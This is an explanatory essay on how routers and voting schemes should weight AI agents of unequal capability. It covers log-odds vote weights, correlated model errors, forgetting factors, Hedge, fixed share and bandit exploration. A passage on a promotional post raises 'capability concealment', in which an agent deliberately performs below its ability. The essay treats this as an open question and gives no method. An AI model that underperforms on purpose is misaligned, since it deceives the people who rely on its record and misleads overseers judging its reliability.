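# Does outcome-based routing give AI agents of very unequal capability the right weight?

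## What is outcome-based routing, and what would correct weighting mean?

Outcome-based routing divides work among AI agents according to how their earlier work turned out. An agent is an AI model together with the instructions, settings and tools that let it carry out tasks. The router is the rule or program that decides which agent receives each task. It can be one central service or a set of small rules, one in each agent. An outcome is the recorded result of a finished task, such as whether a customer's problem went away or whether a program passed its tests. A network of agents can also use these records to set how much each agent's answer counts when several answer the same question.

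Routers can use agents' declarations instead of outcomes. In *Agentic Intent Network (AIN)*, a draft proposal for a shared agent network (Feng, 2026), each agent registers the class of task it can handle, such as diagnosing a certain kind of network fault. The router looks up the class of an incoming request in a table, much as ordinary network equipment looks up an address. The proposal leaves the policy for choosing among suitable agents to a separate layer. Because any agent can declare an ability, that policy could usefully draw on a record of whether each agent's past work succeeded. But the record describes the agent that did the past work, which may no longer be the agent that will do the next task.

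### One task through the loop

Suppose ten agents answer requests at a software company's support desk. (The numbers in this example are invented.) All ten run the same model, and each resolves 70% of the requests it receives. Then the operator of one agent, J, replaces its model with a much better one, and nobody notifies the router of the change. J now resolves 95% of its requests.

A request comes in. The router consults its table of scores, which stand at 0.70 for every agent, and happens to pick J. J writes an answer. A judge, who may be the customer, an employee or another AI model, decides whether the answer solved the problem and enters a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The router then mixes the new result into J's old score:

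new score = 0.95 × old score + 0.05 × result

The 0.95 applied to the old score is a forgetting factor, a number below 1 that discounts old results each time a new one arrives. J succeeded, so its score rises from 0.70 to 0.715. The loop repeats with the next request.

The new score's effect on J's workload depends on how the router uses scores. A router that assigns tasks in proportion to scores will raise J's share of requests from 10% to 10.2%. Even if J's score rose to its true value of 0.95, J would receive only 13.1%. A router that always picks the highest score will send J every request after that single success, and it would have done the same for any of the nine unchanged agents that happened to succeed first. Both routers have the same record, so we can't call either right or wrong without knowing what the weight is for.

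### Routing share, vote weight and authority

People use "weight" for at least three quantities in a network like this. Routing share is the fraction of tasks that an agent receives. Vote weight is how much its answer counts when the network combines several answers. Authority is what the agent may do or decide without a check. Under-weighting means giving an agent too little of any of these, and over-weighting means giving it too much. Judging either requires a standard, which is different for each quantity.

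The correct routing share is the one that gives the best expected result for the cost. If a solved request is worth V, and an agent solves it with probability p at a cost of c, the router should choose the agent with the highest pV − c. Suppose J costs $2.00 per request and the other agents cost $0.50. J adds 25 percentage points of success for an extra $1.50, so it is the better choice whenever a solution is worth more than $6. A forgotten password may be worth less than that, and an outage at a large client far more. J's correct share is therefore the fraction of requests worth more than $6, plus or minus a few used for exploration, in which the router tries agents that do not currently look best to learn how good they are. That fraction could be 5% or 90%, because it depends on the mix of requests as much as on J's ability.

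According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's new model scores 53 on the benchmarking firm's Intelligence Index against 52 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but costs 2.7 times as much per task. Argon's price of $1.99 per task includes a 50% launch discount. When the discount ends, the price will double, and Argon's correct routing share will fall even though its outcomes haven't changed. A router that stores only successes and failures would have no record of the price change.

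The correct vote weights, by contrast, are those that give the most accurate combined answer. Suppose the support desk puts a yes-or-no question to all ten agents, with yes and no equally likely beforehand, and assume for now that the agents make their errors independently. The odds that an answer is right are 19 to 1 (95% against 5%) for J and only 7 to 3 for each of the others. If the nine others split six to three against J, their net majority of three gives odds of (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, so J's answer is still more likely to be right. If they split seven to two against J, their net majority of five gives odds of about 69 to 1, and the network should side with the seven. J's answer should therefore count as several votes, but a large enough majority should still be able to outvote it.

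But the nine unchanged agents all run the same model, so they may make the same mistakes. If they always did, nine matching answers would carry no more information than one, and J's answer should win even against all nine. Similarity between agents therefore matters a great deal when weighting votes, though it doesn't matter when choosing one agent to handle a request.

An agent should have no more authority than the evidence of its reliability supports. Imagine that J has handled 60 refunds under supervision without an error. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. If a mistaken refund costs the company $40, the expected loss is at most around $2 per refund, so a $3 human check isn't worth paying for. But mistakenly deleting a customer's account might cost $5,000. At the same 5% error rate, the expected loss would be $250 per deletion, so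 the check should stay. A record of refunds is also weak evidence about how reliably J would handle deletions. Decisions about authority should therefore use the highest error rate consistent with the evidence, while routing and voting can use the best estimate.

A network can give J the right weight in one respect and the wrong weight in others. It may correctly send J all the valuable requests, but give J too little say by counting its answer as one vote in ten, and too much authority by letting it delete accounts because it ranks first. A weaker agent that is right 60% of the time may deserve no share of the requests but still deserve a vote, provided its errors differ from the other agents' errors. A network that uses a single score per agent to set routing share, voting weight and authority could therefore get all three right only by luck.

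### Where the question comes from

In *The Alignment Problem Has an Architectural Assumption. QIS Breaks It*, Rory asked what happens to outcome-based routing when agents become very unequal. The post is promotional. Rory writes under the name of the Quadratic Intelligence Swarm (QIS) protocol, a design for agent networks without a central controller, and cites 39 provisional patents, which are filings, not granted patents. In QIS, each agent condenses what it has learned into a packet of about 512 bytes and labels it by subject. A distributed hash table (a lookup system spread across many computers, with no central index) carries the packet to agents working on similar matters, which combine the packets they receive and issue new ones.

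Near the end of the post, Rory asks about "capability jumps", sudden large improvements in what an agent can do. If some agents become much more capable than others, does weighting by outcomes correctly identify them, or does it reward capability concealment, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability to be rated lower? Rory suggests that an agent that understates its ability might receive more work, but doesn't explain why. The post offers no experiment, simulation or proof on either side, so it is useful only as a statement of the question.

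Rory's post is unclear about whether QIS weights agents by outcomes. Rory writes that the best expert's packets come to carry more weight with "No reputation layer or routing weight mechanism required". A reputation layer is a system that publishes summaries of each agent's past conduct. A few paragraphs later, Rory writes that a faulty or malicious agent "gets trust-scored down", after which its packets carry less weight and travel less widely. This seems to contradict the earlier claim, because a trust score that lowers an agent's weight is a weighting mechanism.

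Rory also relies on an "honest majority" to outweigh inaccurate packets. This is a reasonable defence against a few bad agents, but the majority will also outweigh an agent that has just become far better than all the others wherever its answers differ from the common view. Rory expects real results to confirm accurate packets over time, which would help, but does not say how long this takes or which prevails when the results and the majority disagree. Rory does acknowledge that somebody has to choose what counts as an outcome. For example, a hospital network that records readmissions will favour agents that reduce readmissions, whether or not the patients are healthier.

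Rory's question also leaves out the error of over-weighting. A network might correctly detect a jump in an agent's capability and then give that agent too many tasks, too many votes or too much freedom. This can happen without any concealment or faulty record if the routing rule turns good scores into more influence than they justify.

### How far apart agents already are

Some agents do suddenly pull away from others, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. This test is made of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that humans can solve all of the games and that the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. On 1 June the new record was 1.5% (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Less than eight weeks later the record was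 30.16% (*Claude Opus 5*, ARC Prize, 2026), and in early September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize).

The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which gives models from every company the same minimal interface. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, but that score is not comparable with the Standard ones. In June ARC Prize changed its instructions to models and, to save an estimated $40,000, did not retest the six models it had already measured. The March figures might therefore have been somewhat higher under the new wording, but the wording is unlikely to account for much of a rise from under 1% to 62.7%.

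A rising record is a problem for a router because the agents' scores have not all risen together. The table gives scores from ARC Prize's list for five entries dated between 2 September and 19 October 2026, on ARC-AGI-3 and on ARC-AGI-1, a much older set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 2 September | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October | 98.5% | 97.46% |
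| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 7 October | 89.0% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October | 89.0% | 0.42% |
| Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 19 October | 88.5% | 0.17% |

The list appears to show each model's best result on any harness, so the highest scores in the last column overstate typical performance. Even so, models ten points apart on ARC-AGI-1 are nearly a hundred points apart on the harder test. The ten agents would look broadly similar in a router's records if its tasks were like those in ARC-AGI-1, but would fall into two classes if the tasks were harder.

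On paid professional work the gaps look smaller, at least among the leaders. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* gives results from the Vals Index, which weights fields such as finance, law and coding by their share of the American economy. Five leading models from five companies score between 54.95% and 68.90%. Rankings can also change when the models stay the same. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, reports that Artificial Analysis made its index stricter in late October, with a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and that Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. How much better one agent is than another therefore depends on the tasks used to compare them, and the tasks that matter to a router are the ones its own network receives.

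Replacing an agent's model, as J's operator did, can produce a large jump in capability at once. On the Intelligence Index before that revision, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Argon 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its lighter Flash line. An agent can also jump while its model stays the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game where no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, it completed all six levels. Astra's score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort testers selected, and the run at the highest setting cost ARC Prize less ($26,098) than the run at the low setting ($38,166). A router that keeps one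 record per model name would average these very different agents into one score.

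## How much weight should a much stronger agent receive?

A network can calculate how many votes a strong agent's answer should be worth if it has every agent's accuracy. We assume for now that it does, since estimating accuracy from results is a separate problem. In a simple example, eleven agents answer yes-or-no questions without discussing them. One is right 99% of the time, and the other ten are each right 70% of the time.

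### Deriving the weights

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that each agent is as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no, and that the agents make their errors independently. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, then gives a simple result. When an agent with accuracy p votes yes, the odds of yes are multiplied by p/(1 − p). When it votes no, they are divided by the same amount. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so each agent's vote has the weight

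w = log(p / (1 − p))

This is the log-odds weight. The network adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. That side is always the more probable answer given the votes, so no other way of combining the same votes can be right more often.

Nitzan and Paroush published the rule for groups that share a goal but differ in ability in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Grofman, Owen and Feld included it as the last theorem in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (1983) and credited an unpublished 1979 proof by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Engineers had already used the same mathematics for pattern recognition and automata, as Shapley and Grofman acknowledged in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). If yes is more likely than no beforehand, the network adds the logarithm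 of those prior odds to the total for yes and leaves the agents' weights unchanged.

With natural logarithms, the strong agent's weight is log(99) = 4.60 and each weak agent's is log(7/3) = 0.85, so the strong agent's vote is worth about 5.4 weak votes. It should outvote five weak agents who all disagree with it, because it is right 59% of the time in that case. If six disagree, it is right only 38% of the time and should be outvoted. When all ten weak agents vote, only their net majority counts. A seven-to-three split against the strong agent leaves a net four opposing votes, too few to outvote it, while an eight-to-two split leaves six, enough to do so.

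If weights were instead proportional to accuracy, the strong agent would get 0.99 and each weak agent 0.70. Two weak agents that disagree with it would then outvote it with a total of 1.40. The strong agent's weight would be only 1.4 times a weak agent's, although a weak agent makes 30 times as many errors. An agent that guesses at random would get a weight of 0.50, although its log-odds weight is zero. An agent that is right only 30% of the time has a negative log-odds weight, so the network should count its vote for the other side. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) points out that such an agent is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time.

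### Comparing three methods

Under equal voting, the group is right when at least six of the eleven agents are right. If the strong agent is right, at least five of the ten weak agents must also be right, which happens 95.27% of the time. If the strong agent is wrong, at least six weak agents must be right, which happens 84.97% of the time. Under log-odds voting, the group overrules the strong agent only when eight or more weak agents oppose it.

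| Method | Group right when the strong agent is right | Group right when the strong agent is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 95.27% | 84.97% | 0.99 × 0.9527 + 0.01 × 0.8497 = 95.2% |
| Strong agent alone | 100% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Log-odds votes | 99.84% | 38.28% | 0.99 × 0.9984 + 0.01 × 0.3828 = 99.2% |

Weights proportional to accuracy do no better than equal votes here, because the two methods make the same decision on every question. Under both, a six-to-four majority of the weak agents outvotes the strong agent.

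Over 10,000 questions, the strong agent alone makes 100 errors and equal voting makes about 484. Log-odds voting corrects 38 of the strong agent's errors and overturns 16 of its right answers, so it makes about 22 fewer errors than the strong agent alone. Under-weighting the strong agent therefore causes far more errors than ignoring the weak ones. Avoiding those 22 errors may not be worth the price. If a weak agent charges $0.50 per answer, as at the support desk, ten extra answers to each of 10,000 questions cost $50,000, or about $2,200 for each error avoided.

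The network doesn't need a precise estimate of the strong agent's accuracy because, as Shapley and Grofman observe, many different sets of weights lead to the same decisions. In this group, any weight between four and six times a weak agent's leads to the same decisions. That range corresponds to an accuracy between about 97% and 99.4%.

Questions with more than two possible answers need a different formula. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, show that with K options, the best weight is log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)) if errors are independent and wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, the strong agent's weight becomes 5.69 and each weak agent's 1.95. Three weak agents that agree should then outvote the strong agent, compared with six when there were two options, because three independent agents would rarely pick the same wrong option by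 chance. But this makes the result depend even more on the agents' errors being independent. If one wrong option is especially tempting, agreement on it is much weaker evidence.

### When the strongest agent should decide alone

An agent should decide alone when its weight exceeds the sum of all the others' weights, because the others could not outvote it even if they all agreed. Five weak agents have a total weight of 4.24, less than the strong agent's 4.60, so in a group of six the network can skip their votes. A sixth weak agent brings the total to 5.08, and the weak agents can then outvote the strong one, but only when all six agree. With ten weak agents, the strong agent would have to be right more than 99.98% of the time before it should decide alone.

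The best voting rule can change abruptly when one agent improves. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, three voters are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best voter should decide alone, because a simple majority would be right only 67.3% of the time. If the weakest voter improves to 65%, the other two voters together outweigh the best one, whose weight hasn't changed, and a simple majority becomes the best rule, at 71.9%. Log-odds weights make this adjustment automatically, since each depends only on that agent's own accuracy. A network can therefore calculate an agent's weight once and use it in any group, so long as the agents' errors are independent.

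Neither equal voting nor relying on the strongest agent alone is best in general. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush derive both rules as special cases of one theorem, with weighted majorities in between. Grofman and colleagues suggested that, in large groups, optimal weights would improve little on equal ones. The example supports this if errors are independent. With twenty-six weak agents and the strong one, equal voting would be right 99.04% of the time, slightly more often than the strong agent alone.

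### When weak agents share their errors

The ten weak agents may make the same mistakes as one another, like the nine support-desk agents that run the same model. If they always do, their combined weight should be 0.85, the weight of a single weak agent, and they should never overrule the strong agent. A network that assumed their errors were independent would give them a combined weight of 8.47. They would then overrule the strong agent whenever they disagreed with it, and the group's accuracy would fall to 70%, even if the network had recorded every agent's accuracy correctly.

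Partial copying is nearly as damaging. Grofman and colleagues give a formula for a bloc of n voters in which each member either copies a leader, with probability a, or answers independently. If all n agree, their combined weight is

log(p/q) + (n − 1) × log((a + (1 − a)p) / (a + (1 − a)q))

where q = 1 − p. If nine of the weak agents copy the tenth on a third of the questions, the weight of a unanimous ten falls from 8.47 to 4.50. That is just below the strong agent's 4.60, so even all ten together should not overrule it.

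Shapley and Grofman propose dividing voters into blocs with correlated errors, finding the best voting rule within each bloc, and giving each bloc a single weight, the log-odds of its accuracy as a whole. For AI agents, an obvious first attempt would be to treat all agents running the same model as one bloc. The method is only approximate if blocs also share errors with each other, and weighted voting fails altogether under some forms of dependence. In one of their examples, somebody has deceived exactly one of three voters and nobody knows which, so a unanimous vote must be wrong.

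### How often language models make the same mistakes

Today's models share many of their errors, even when different companies built them. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5-chat, Qwen3-235b and Gemini-2.5-flash, on 8,366 true-or-false medical questions from the MEDMCQA dataset. They assumed that a model errs when a hidden score, based on the question's difficulty and the model's own quirks, falls below a threshold. They then estimated how strongly these scores were correlated between models. The average correlation was 0.55, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete overlap. Correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU dataset, correlations across families were higher, at 0.6 to 0.7.

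At such levels, adding more weak agents cannot make up for their weakness. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if every pair of models has the same correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of models with accuracy p cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.70 and ρ = 0.55, the floor is about 24%. An unlimited crowd of such agents could match the strong agent's 1% error rate only if the correlation were about 0.05 or less, far below anything the medical test found.

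Diversity still helped a little. The best five-model group for the medical questions, chosen for the information each model added, combined strong models from several companies and was wrong 16.3% of the time. The five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, were wrong 17.0% of the time. But GPT-5-chat alone was wrong only 16.9% of the time in one of the runs, so the best group lowered the error rate by only roughly half a percentage point compared with a single model. Choosing mainly for diversity brought in models that were right only 66% to 71% of the time, and the error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

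Ai and colleagues' experiments also show how shared errors can undo the advantage of good weights. They combined answers from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, all models from 2024, using log-odds weights inferred from how the models' answers agreed. On UltraFeedback, where a model must pick the better of two answers, the weighted vote scored 73.66%, against 72.21% for equal voting and 73.14% for the best model. On MMLU, the weighted vote again beat equal voting, by 90.37% to 89.32%, but GPT-4o alone scored 91.02%. Given Qwen's 89% accuracy, the independence formula predicts that the weighted vote would beat GPT-4o as long as the other two models were slightly better than guessing. Ai and colleagues leave the best single model out of their formal comparison because finding it requires an answer key, which a router with reliable outcome records would have.

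Adding a weaker model from each of the four families lowered the weighted vote's accuracy to between 88.49% and 88.64% on MMLU and to 72.44% on UltraFeedback. Extra votes can't lower accuracy if the network weights them correctly, so either the models' errors overlapped or the weights were wrong. The errors clearly overlapped on a harder subset of MMLU, the questions on which at least two of the four strong models had picked the same wrong option. Equal voting scored 17.23% on this subset, and the best weighted vote scored 24.79%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

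Li found a similar pattern among judge models, which decide which of two answers is better. On JudgeBench, with 38 judges from nine families, equal voting was right 70.4% of the time, accuracy-proportional voting 70.7% and log-odds voting 73.9%. Using only the three most accurate judges raised accuracy to 80.3%. On RewardBench, with 104 judges, log-odds voting scored 93.6% and the top three 95.7%. If errors were independent and the accuracies known, dropping judges could never help. Log-odds voting seems to have counted the discarded judges' shared mistakes as independent evidence.

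Li nevertheless argues for keeping weak judges when the aim is to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. This is sound in principle, because a network with an exact model of how judges' errors are related could ignore a useless vote, so adding one would do no harm. Li's experiments seem to support this. After a correction fitted to labelled examples, the full JudgeBench panel had a log loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) of 0.016, against 0.019 for the top five judges. But a log loss of 0.016 corresponds to typically giving the right answer a probability of about 98%. It is hard to see how a simple correction could achieve that using votes that were right 74% of the time, so the result needs independent confirmation.

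### When a weaker model adds something

A weaker model can help only on questions that it alone answers correctly, which *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) calls the rescue set. It can do harm on questions that only the stronger model answers correctly, called the damage set. The damage set is larger by the difference between the models' accuracies. If the strong agent and one weak agent err independently, the rescue set contains 0.7% of questions and the damage set 29.7%. A weaker model is therefore useful only if the network is much more likely to follow it on rescue questions than on damage questions.

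Ali tested all 45 pairs of ten open-weight models. Each model answered every question 24 times, and the vote combined the share of times each model gave each answer, so even a lightly weighted model could tip the balance when the stronger model's answers were split. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the weaker models answered some questions correctly that the stronger ones got wrong, but these rescues were only about a fifth to a half as common as they would be if the models' errors were independent. Giving the weaker model 40% of the vote helped 20 of the 45 pairs, by at most 2.7 percentage points. In digital-forensics investigations, where the gaps between models were wider relative to the number of possible rescues, the same split helped only 7 pairs and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on average. For 35 of the 45 pairs in these investigations, none of the weights Ali tried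 for the weaker model improved on the stronger model alone.

### Why weights must differ by task

Two of Ali's models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, were the strongest pair on all three of the test sets, but needed different weights on each.

| Task | Gemma alone | Qwen alone | Best weight for the weaker model (stronger = 1) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 69.0% | 67.9% | 1 | 1.9 |
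| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.1% | 86.1% | 0 | none |
| Digital forensics | 22.4% | 31.1% | 1/12 to 1/6 | 1.5 |

Gemma was stronger on both sets of written questions, and Qwen was clearly stronger at forensics. The forensic gain comes from just two questions, so its size is uncertain. The loss from getting the weights backwards is much clearer. Giving Gemma four times Qwen's weight on forensics lowered accuracy by 8.7 points.

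A single average weight can be too low for some tasks and too high for others. For example, the strong agent might be right 99% of the time on software questions but only 60% on billing questions. If it receives equal numbers of each, its average accuracy is 79.5%, which gives a weight of 1.36. Two weak agents can then outvote it on software questions, when it should take six. On billing questions it outvotes a single weak agent, although its correct weight there is only 0.41, less than half the weak agent's. A network should therefore keep separate weights for kinds of task on which the agents' relative strengths differ. In a test on SuperGPQA, Ali set the weight for each pair of models using 40% of the questions and applied it to the rest. The average pair scored 0.51 points above its stronger member, compared with 0.77 points below it under equal weights.

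### Does an honest majority outweigh bad answers?

Rory's QIS post relied on an honest majority to outweigh inaccurate information. All ten weak agents in the example are honest, but when they outvote the strong agent, it is usually right. With equal votes and independent errors, the weak agents outvote the strong agent on 5.5% of questions, and the strong agent is right on about 85% of those. If the ten always give the same answer, they outvote it on about 30% of questions, and it is right on nearly 98% of those.

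A network can also wrongly treat disagreement as a sign of inaccuracy. Grofman and colleagues proposed grading voters without an answer key, by how often each agrees with the majority. This works fairly well when the agents' errors are independent. The strong agent agrees with the majority 94.5% of the time and each weak agent about 71%, so the ranking is right, although the strong agent's weight is 2.84 when it should be 4.60. The method fails completely when the weak agents all make the same errors. Each weak agent then agrees with the majority every time and appears perfect, while the strong agent agrees only 69.6% of the time and appears to be the worst of the eleven.

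The strong agent adds most on questions where it is an outlier, but its votes on those questions look the same as those of an agent that is wrong until the true result arrives. If the network accepts the majority's answer as the result and never checks the disputed questions, the strong agent's record will show a failure each time it was right and the others were wrong.

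## How quickly does a record of outcomes register a jump in capability?

The calculations so far assumed that each agent's accuracy is known. In practice the network must estimate it from results, and just after a jump nearly all of those results come from the agent's old model. Suppose two agents each have 200 tasks on record, the first with a 60% success rate and the second with 80%. The first agent's operator then installs a model that succeeds 95% of the time, while the second agent stays at 80%. We'll call them the upgraded agent and the rival, and assume that all tasks are equally hard and that the judge makes no mistakes.

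### Plain and discounted averages

A plain average counts every result equally. The upgraded agent starts with 120 successes in 200 tasks, so after n more tasks its average will be about

(120 + 0.95n) / (200 + n)

This exceeds 0.80 once 0.15n is greater than 40, which takes 267 tasks. The delay grows with the length of the record, so an agent that had completed 2,000 tasks before the upgrade would need 2,667 more.

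A forgetting factor like the support desk's shortens the delay. With a factor of 0.98, the upgraded agent's score after n tasks will be about

0.95 − 0.35 × 0.98ⁿ

This exceeds 0.80 once 0.98ⁿ falls below 0.43, which takes 42 tasks.

Discounting old outcomes makes an agent's score noisier. If an agent's true success rate is p and the forgetting factor is γ, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)). The rival's score therefore fluctuates by about 4 percentage points even though the rival hasn't changed. A plain average of its outcomes would be off by about 2.8 points after 200 tasks, and by less with every further task. The last column of the table shows how often this noise would rank a steady agent that is right 78% of the time above one that is right 80% of the time.

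| Forgetting factor | Tasks for the upgraded agent to pass the rival | Fluctuation in the rival's score | 78% agent ranked above 80% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17 | 6.4 points | 41% of the time |
| 0.98 | 42 | 4.0 points | 36% |
| 0.99 | 85 | 2.8 points | 31% |
| 0.997 | 282 | 1.6 points | 19% |

With a factor of 0.997, the score responds even more slowly than the plain average here, because the update rule gives the starting score of 60% as much weight as a record of many more than 200 tasks.

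Noise disrupts rankings most when agents are close in capability, which is also when a wrong ranking does the least harm. At a factor of 0.98, confusing the 78% and 80% agents loses fewer than one success per hundred tasks. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) found a similarly small loss in simulations of a router that divides requests among three language models. Tuning the router only for stable conditions led to no forgetting, but a factor of 0.997 lowered its performance under those conditions by only about 0.08%. Two of the three models were almost equally good, which probably helped keep the loss small.

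### Hedge and the accumulated deficit

Instead of ranking agents by their averages, a network can give each a weight and cut it after every failure. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, adapted an earlier rule of this kind into a general method for dividing resources among options, usually called Hedge. After each task, the network updates every agent's weight:

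new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and η is a learning rate. The network then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With η = 0.5, each failure cuts an agent's weight by 39% before rescaling.

When the upgrade arrives, the upgraded agent has 80 failures and its rival has 40. The 40 extra failures leave the upgraded agent with about two billionths of the rival's weight. From then on it fails on 5% of tasks and the rival on 20%, so the gap shrinks by an average of 0.15 failures per task and takes 267 tasks to close, just as with the plain average. A higher learning rate wouldn't shorten the recovery, because it magnifies the effect of old and new failures equally.

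This is not a mistake by the standard of Hedge's guarantee, which compares the network with the best single agent over the whole period. After 200 more tasks, the upgraded agent has a total of about 90 failures and the rival has 80, so the rival is still the best single choice in hindsight. But a network that used the rival for the first 200 tasks and the upgraded agent for the next 200 would have had only 50 failures. A network whose agents can jump in capability needs a method designed for a standard that allows such switches.

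### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, provided such a method. Fixed share makes the Hedge update and then redistributes a small fraction α of the total weight equally among all n agents:

new weight = (1 − α) × Hedge weight + α/n

No agent's weight can now fall below α/n, however many failures it has on record.

With α = 0.01, η = 0.5 and average failure rates in place of individual results, the weaker agent's weight under fixed share settles at about 5% during the first 200 tasks. After the upgrade, it passes 50% within about 31 tasks, compared with 267 under Hedge. If the upgrade came after 2,000 tasks instead of 200, fixed share would still take about 31 tasks, but Hedge would take 2,667.

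A drawback of fixed share is that the weaker agent keeps 5% of the weight before the upgrade, and the rival keeps about 6% afterwards. If the network assigns tasks in proportion to weight, it loses about one success per hundred tasks both before and after the upgrade. With individual results in place of averages, the weights would swing more, because a single failure changes a weight so much.

Herbster and Warmuth's guarantee compares the network with the best sequence that switches agents k times. When losses per task are at most 1, the network's extra loss relative to that sequence grows with k and with the logarithm of the number of agents, but not with the length of the record. According to *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017), a well-tuned fixed share does about as well as a method that keeps a separate weight for every sequence. With ten agents, 1,000 tasks and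 three switches, there are about 1.7 trillion such sequences, while fixed share needs only ten weights.

Someone still has to choose α, and the right value depends on how often the best agent changes, which nobody knows in advance. At 0 the method becomes Hedge, and at 1 it doesn't use the record at all. The 2017 paper also describes a version in which α declines over time. That would suit a network whose agents change less over time, but not one whose operators keep installing new models.

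### When the router sees only the chosen agent's results

Hedge and fixed share both need every agent's result on every task. A network that collects votes can record these results because all its agents answer. But a router usually sends each task to only one agent, so there is no record of how the others would have done. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who sees only the payout of the machine he plays.

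A router learns more slowly when it sees only the chosen agent's result than when it sees every agent's. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases for a router that can check only a limited number of outcomes. It bounds the router's regret, which is the shortfall against always choosing the best agent. The bound is larger by a factor of √K, where K is the number of agents, when the router sees only the chosen agent's result. With ten agents, that router would need ten times as many checks to get the same bound.

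In the example, a router that always picks the highest score sends every task to the rival, so the upgraded agent gets no new results and its score stays at 60%. If the router gives the upgraded agent 1% of tasks for exploration, collecting 42 results takes about 4,200 network tasks. With a plain average, it would take about 26,700 tasks.

A fall in capability shows up much sooner than a rise. Suppose the leading agent drops from 95% to 60% while its rival stays at 80%. The leader is receiving nearly all the tasks, so with a forgetting factor of 0.98 its score falls below the rival's after about 28 of them. The router would take 150 times as long to register the upgrade. Routing on past results therefore tends to correct over-weighting much faster than under-weighting.

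More exploration reduces this imbalance. At 10% instead of 1%, the router would need 420 network tasks to collect the 42 results, and would avoid about 570 failures caused by continuing to use the rival after the upgrade. But before the upgrade, the extra exploration sends another 9% of tasks to an agent that is 20 points worse, which adds 18 failures per thousand tasks. The higher rate reduces total failures if an upgrade of this size happens more often than about once in 31,500 tasks.

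Training a router on its own logs can make the problem worse. In *RouterWorld* (2026), routers trained to predict good choices from their own past decisions reinforced their initial blind spots. Methods that adjusted the probability of each choice according to its reward explored alternatives more readily. But the quality of the first choices still mattered. Routers were trained on logs from three starting policies of different quality, and none beat the policy that had produced its logs on the main measure, which combined quality with response time.

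### Rules that decide when to explore

A fixed exploration rate gives the same attention to an agent with 2 results and an agent with 2,000. Upper-confidence rules instead add a bonus to each agent's average, larger when the agent has few results, and choose the highest total. A standard version is

average + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of tasks so far in the network and n the number that this agent has completed. At the moment of the upgrade, the upgraded agent's total is 0.60 + 0.24 and the rival's is 0.80 + 0.24. The rival's bonus then shrinks as it receives more tasks, while the upgraded agent's slowly grows. The router first tries the upgraded agent after about 2,200 more tasks. Each success then raises the agent's average by more than its bonus falls, so the router usually stays with it.

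A router that uses Thompson sampling explores by chance. It represents its uncertainty about each agent's success rate as a probability distribution, draws a random value from each distribution, and picks the agent with the highest draw. In lvlup-sw's *Agent Selection*, a tutorial for a library that coordinates AI agents, every agent starts with an imaginary record of two successes and two failures in each category of task, and each real result adds to one of the counts. For the two agents in the example, the distributions hardly overlap, so the router would pick the upgraded agent less than once in 100,000 tasks, and even less often as the rival's record grew.

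The tutorial's seven task categories make a general upgrade even slower to detect. Separate records are valuable when agents' strengths differ by task, but each record then has to register the upgrade separately. At 42 results per category, that takes 294 results instead of 42.

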